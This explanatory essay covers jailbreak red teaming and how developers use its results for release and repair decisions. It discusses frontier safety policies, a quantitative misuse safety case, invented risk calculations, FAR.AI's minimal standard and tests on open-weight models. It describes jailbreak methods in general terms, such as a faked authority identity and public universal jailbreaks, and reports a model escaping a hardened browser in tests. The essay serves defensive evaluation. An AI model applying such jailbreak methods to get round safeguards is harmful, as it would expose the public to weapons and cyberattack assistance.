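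Keeping a technique secret may only delay its spread. Pliny the Liberator independently developed a similar jailbreak soon afterwards and posted it publicly. A developer who receives a confidential report should start on a fix immediately, because someone else may soon find the same weakness.

The researcher also had trouble telling whether their reports had any effect. Grok models had been among the easiest to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but resisted the same prompt much better in later tests. SpaceXAI might have fixed that weakness or improved its safeguards generally, but it had confirmed neither. A short reply with the date of any fix would have helped the researcher decide when it was safe to publish more.

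## Using the results to decide on release and repair

A developer that knows how hard its model is to jailbreak still has to decide whether that is hard enough. Most leading developers have published a policy for this decision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting a release.

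### Capability thresholds and the evidence they call for

The developer first tests what the model can do without its safeguards. If the model's abilities cross a threshold in the policy, the developer has to add safeguards before release, and red teaming supplies much of the evidence that they are strong enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" that risk. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leaders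 can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

This version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

Astra's release followed this procedure closely. The model got a perfect score on a benchmark for writing exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into its training data. OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and in that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, delayed parts of its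 development and release, and strengthened its safeguards. It then checked that jailbreaks from earlier test rounds still failed and ran new automated attacks. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what success rate or number of hours would have made it wait longer.

The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only the bare model, without the classifiers that also screen customers' requests. Some of the tests are well designed for a release decision. In the fixed tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. In another test, the attackers adapted over several messages, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt they were allowed. But attacking models had written the fixed prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly. The comparison with them therefore probably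 exaggerates Astra's improvement, and the same bias may affect the refusal rates that OpenAI announced for its cyber jailbreak tests.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July and still current in early December, sets a higher standard of evidence for more capable attackers. At the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novices and known weapons, the developer should make a strong case that jailbreakers cannot reliably keep getting past its safeguards. At the higher threshold, it should make that case even for a well-funded team with recent PhDs from top universities. A public contest can help to meet the lower standard but is weak evidence for the higher one.

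These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises less for itself. It plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and it expects to meet this lower standard but does not guarantee it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

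Anthropic has also tried to make strong red teaming available on demand. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic itself judged whether the automated findings were more substantial than the bounties', but such a system could test every new version before release.

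The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes where the industry agrees. Most members' cyber thresholds concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and its ability to conduct whole attacks without human help. The Forum wants red teams to test systems as customers will use them, but it doesn't define "significant" help or say how much evidence is enough. It also notes that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. A developer could therefore follow its own policy without testing its safeguards against state attackers.

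### A safety case for misuse

Phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" and "strong case" don't specify how the red team's results should determine the decision. A developer can make that connection with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous or, once that is no longer true, that its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

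*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt as one taking more than two weeks. The developer has to show that the model adds less than some amount T to the expected harm.

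Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps needed to cause the harm. They keep these requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The results show how many requests each tester got answered as they spent more time, which the developer plots as a curve.

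Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more skilled than the novices they imitate. They would hire contractors for their record of getting past safeguards, pay them for success, and make sure they own no shares in the developer.

The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score, because banning them every time they were caught would interrupt their work and make the results erratic. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

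The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r answers past the safeguards. If Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day, the safeguards delay the attacker's progress like this:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success after a given time. For example, suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers to have a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected model, that takes 20 days. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 10% only on day 80, and many novices would have given up by then.

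The developer therefore also needs an estimate of how long attackers persist. If a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how attackers are spread over the time they are willing to spend, the expected annual harm is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the protected model and again with no model. The difference is the model's uplift, and the developer releases the model only if the uplift is below T.

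Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone later finds a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to use the help they get. They conclude that a developer who always responds within one month would be quick enough. That response would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave that case unsolved.

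Laying out the argument this way shows that it depends on three claims: the test requests are representative, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones in use, and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers. A critic can challenge each claim separately, but would find it much harder to challenge a general statement that the safeguards are strong.

The estimate itself deserves less confidence. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They assume that safeguards hinder attackers only by taking up their time and, in the simulation, that a public jailbreak does not encourage more people to try. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns training rather than misuse, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will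 be difficult.

### An illustrative calculation

The same reasoning works with a few invented numbers in place of the curves. Each year, 1,000 people would like to use a model for a serious attack. Only 2% of them persist long enough to find a jailbreak, and the developer bans half of those before they succeed. For the remaining ten, the model's help raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%. The expected number of extra successes per year is:

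1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2

That is one extra successful attack every five years on average. A developer might accept that rate for small thefts, but surely not for attacks that cause a pandemic.

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are also invented.

| Input | Example | Possible range | Extra successes per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
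| Would-be attackers | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 0.02 to 2 | Police and intelligence work |
| Share who persist long enough | 2% | 0.2% to 100% | 0.02 to 10 | Red teaming for the time needed, other evidence for attackers' patience |
| Share banned first | 50% | 90% to 20% | 0.04 to 0.32 | A separate test of bans |
| Rise in chance of success | 2 points | 1 to 10 points | 0.1 to 1 | Capability tests and trials with people |

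Persistence affects the result most because the result is proportional to each of the four factors (for bans, the share who escape them), and persistence varies far more than the others. If someone publishes a jailbreak that anybody can copy, the share of people who can use one could jump from 2% to nearly 100%, and the expected number of extra successes would rise from 0.2 to 10. It might rise further, because people with a working prompt trigger fewer blocks and so are harder to catch.

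Red teaming can show that a jailbreak takes 200 hours to find, but not how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them would spend 200 hours looking for a jailbreak, or how much damage a successful attack would do. Testers are paid to keep looking, so their persistence is little evidence of how long a would-be terrorist would keep trying.

The inputs can be checked against records of past attacks. If all 1,000 people would try without the model, each with a 1% chance of success, there should already be ten successful attacks a year. That might be plausible for a type of computer crime, but not for biological attacks with mass casualties, where at least one of the inputs would have to be much lower.

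The example also treats the ten remaining attackers as average. People who persist for months are probably more capable than those who give up after a day, so the model's help may be worth more to them. Clymer and colleagues' version handles this better because it makes the chance of success depend on how long each attacker keeps going.

### Repair after release

A developer has to keep updating the estimate after release, because far more people can then look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working throughout deployment and to search social media and black markets for techniques, as an attacker would. The developer in their hypothetical example also buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them.

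Fixing a jailbreak quickly matters a great deal once it is public. If the jailbreak leads to ten extra successes a year, leaving it in place for one month would add about 0.8, four times the total for a normal year. The figure would be lower if attacks take months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This looks optimistic, since Anthropic needed about three weeks to deploy a classifier against the technique that Amazon reported in June 2026.

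After a fix, the developer has to test more than the original prompt. OpenAI's regression tests are a sensible minimum because a later update can reopen an old weakness, but they only show that known jailbreaks still fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a repair by making several altered versions of a jailbreak and giving each to a different tester, who tries to keep it working as the developer patches. The developer should also keep some variants out of the training data. If a classifier blocks all 20 variants it was trained on, it may have learned to recognise only those. Blocking another 20 that it has never seen would be much better evidence that the repair works.

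Every repair can also affect legitimate users. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the 1,000 attackers but also flags 0.5% of two million honest customers during the year. That is 900 attackers and 10,000 honest customers, so only about 8% of the people flagged would be attackers. Banning everyone after one flag would be indefensible. Clymer and colleagues propose a temporary suspension for repeated suspicious requests, then a warning and a ban, with human review before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

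In the illustrative calculation, banning 90% of attackers instead of 50% would cut the extra successes from 0.2 to 0.04, if they cannot easily open new accounts.

If a developer can't make the classifier precise enough, it can restrict who gets the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI initially gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It warned that safety checks might slow or stop other users' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from fixing some of their own weaknesses.

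Restricted access has its own problems. The Frontier Model Forum points out that applicants can fake credentials, trusted organisations can have disloyal employees, and small organisations may lack the staff to complete a demanding approval process. The last resort is to withdraw the model until the developer has a fix. A developer should decide in advance what level of estimated risk would justify withdrawal, because commercial pressure to delay withdrawal will be strongest once customers depend on the model.

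### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Few developers could produce a full safety case quickly, and outsiders would struggle to check one. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its July 2026 leaderboard, is much less demanding. It requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak made from FAR.AI's set of common techniques reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

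Timm and colleagues write that a model that fails is guaranteed to lack "state-of-the-art security". They reason that the techniques are widely accessible and that several developers already stop them with publicly described defences. The failing developer could therefore have done better with ordinary engineering, such as separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning and the answer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in July. If a model is above its developer's own capability threshold, failing should be enough to delay release.

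A failure does not show how much danger the model adds, because the standard does not compare what an attacker could do with and without the model. A model that can supply little more than a textbook could fail badly and still be of little use to an attacker.

Passing shows even less about danger, because the standard, like the leaderboard, leaves out adaptive attacks. For example, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with random or expert-guided combinations, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours, according to CNAS. An attacker who can retry may also succeed with a jailbreak that falls just short of the 75% threshold. A developer should treat a pass as a reason to begin more expensive testing with specialists.

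The standard is still useful as a pass mark because it takes little effort to apply and is the same for every company. It will need regular revision, which FAR.AI plans, because developers can train models specifically against a fixed list of techniques.

### Attackers can use another model

One objection to all this effort is that a blocked attacker can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 shows that this can be easy. The model refused every harmful request made plainly, but three attacks succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for an earlier version took about 15 minutes to apply, and inventing a false identity with special authority took about 45 minutes. According to *Security Stress Test*, the jailbroken model kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

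Professional red-teamers did this work, so a beginner might need longer to develop a new attack. But DeepSeek can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so an attack that works on them now will keep working.

How much this undermines safeguards on other models depends on how good the alternative is. The next table extends the illustrative calculation. It assumes that all 1,000 attackers would use the leading model if it had no safeguards, and that any attackers its safeguards stop would use the open model instead. The table shows total successful attacks per year.

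| | No useful open model | Open model raises chance of success to 2% | Open model raises it to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model without safeguards | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Leading model with safeguards | 10.2 | 20.1 | 30 |
| Attacks prevented | 19.8 | 9.9 | 0 |

In the middle case, the open model halves the benefit of the safeguards, but they still prevent about ten attacks a year. They become pointless only if the open model is as useful to the attacker as the safeguarded one. FAR.AI showed that people can easily get harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but did not show that those answers are as useful as the best closed model's. Safeguards on a leading model limit attackers' access to whatever advantage it has over the alternatives, so they matter most when the model has just been released.

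The objection is also an argument for common rules. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", compares companies partly to put pressure on the weakest. Anthropic drew a different conclusion from similar reasoning when it stopped promising to meet the strictest standards alone. Its worry about losing ground to careless competitors is reasonable, but if every developer waits for the others, attackers will always have a weak model to use. A common minimum would help with models that companies control, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release because it cannot withdraw the model afterward.

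### Stopping misuse downstream

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that misuse may be better stopped at the point where someone tries to do the harm. A request to a model for a polite email about an unpaid invoice usually looks the same whether it comes from a supplier or a fraudster. An email provider can check the sender and any links, and its filter works no matter which model or person wrote the message.

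Clymer and colleagues leave downstream defences out of their safety case, but their formula can include them. These defences reduce either the damage from each successful attack or the attacker's chance of success, with or without AI. The paper's example is using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

In the illustrative example, there are 10.2 successful attacks a year when the leading model has safeguards and no useful open model exists. Making the leading model impossible to jailbreak would reduce this only to 10, while a downstream defence that halved every attacker's chance of success would reduce it to 5.1. The downstream defence would still halve the total if attackers could use an open model instead. So once a model's safeguards are reasonably good, the next dollar may well be better spent on downstream defences.

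But a developer shouldn't abandon its safeguards, because without them the halved total would be 15 rather than 5.1. Downstream defences also take time to build, and they vary with the type of harm. A software company can often issue a patch within days, although many customers will install it late. Nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly, so blocking help at the model matters more in biology than in most areas of cybersecurity.

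The two approaches can also conflict, because a classifier that stops attackers from finding flaws will stop some defenders too. Programmes such as Daybreak Blue are meant to reduce this conflict by giving vetted defenders more access. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that the most advanced defensive tools may reach only well-resourced organisations, so a small hospital could face AI-assisted attackers without comparable help.
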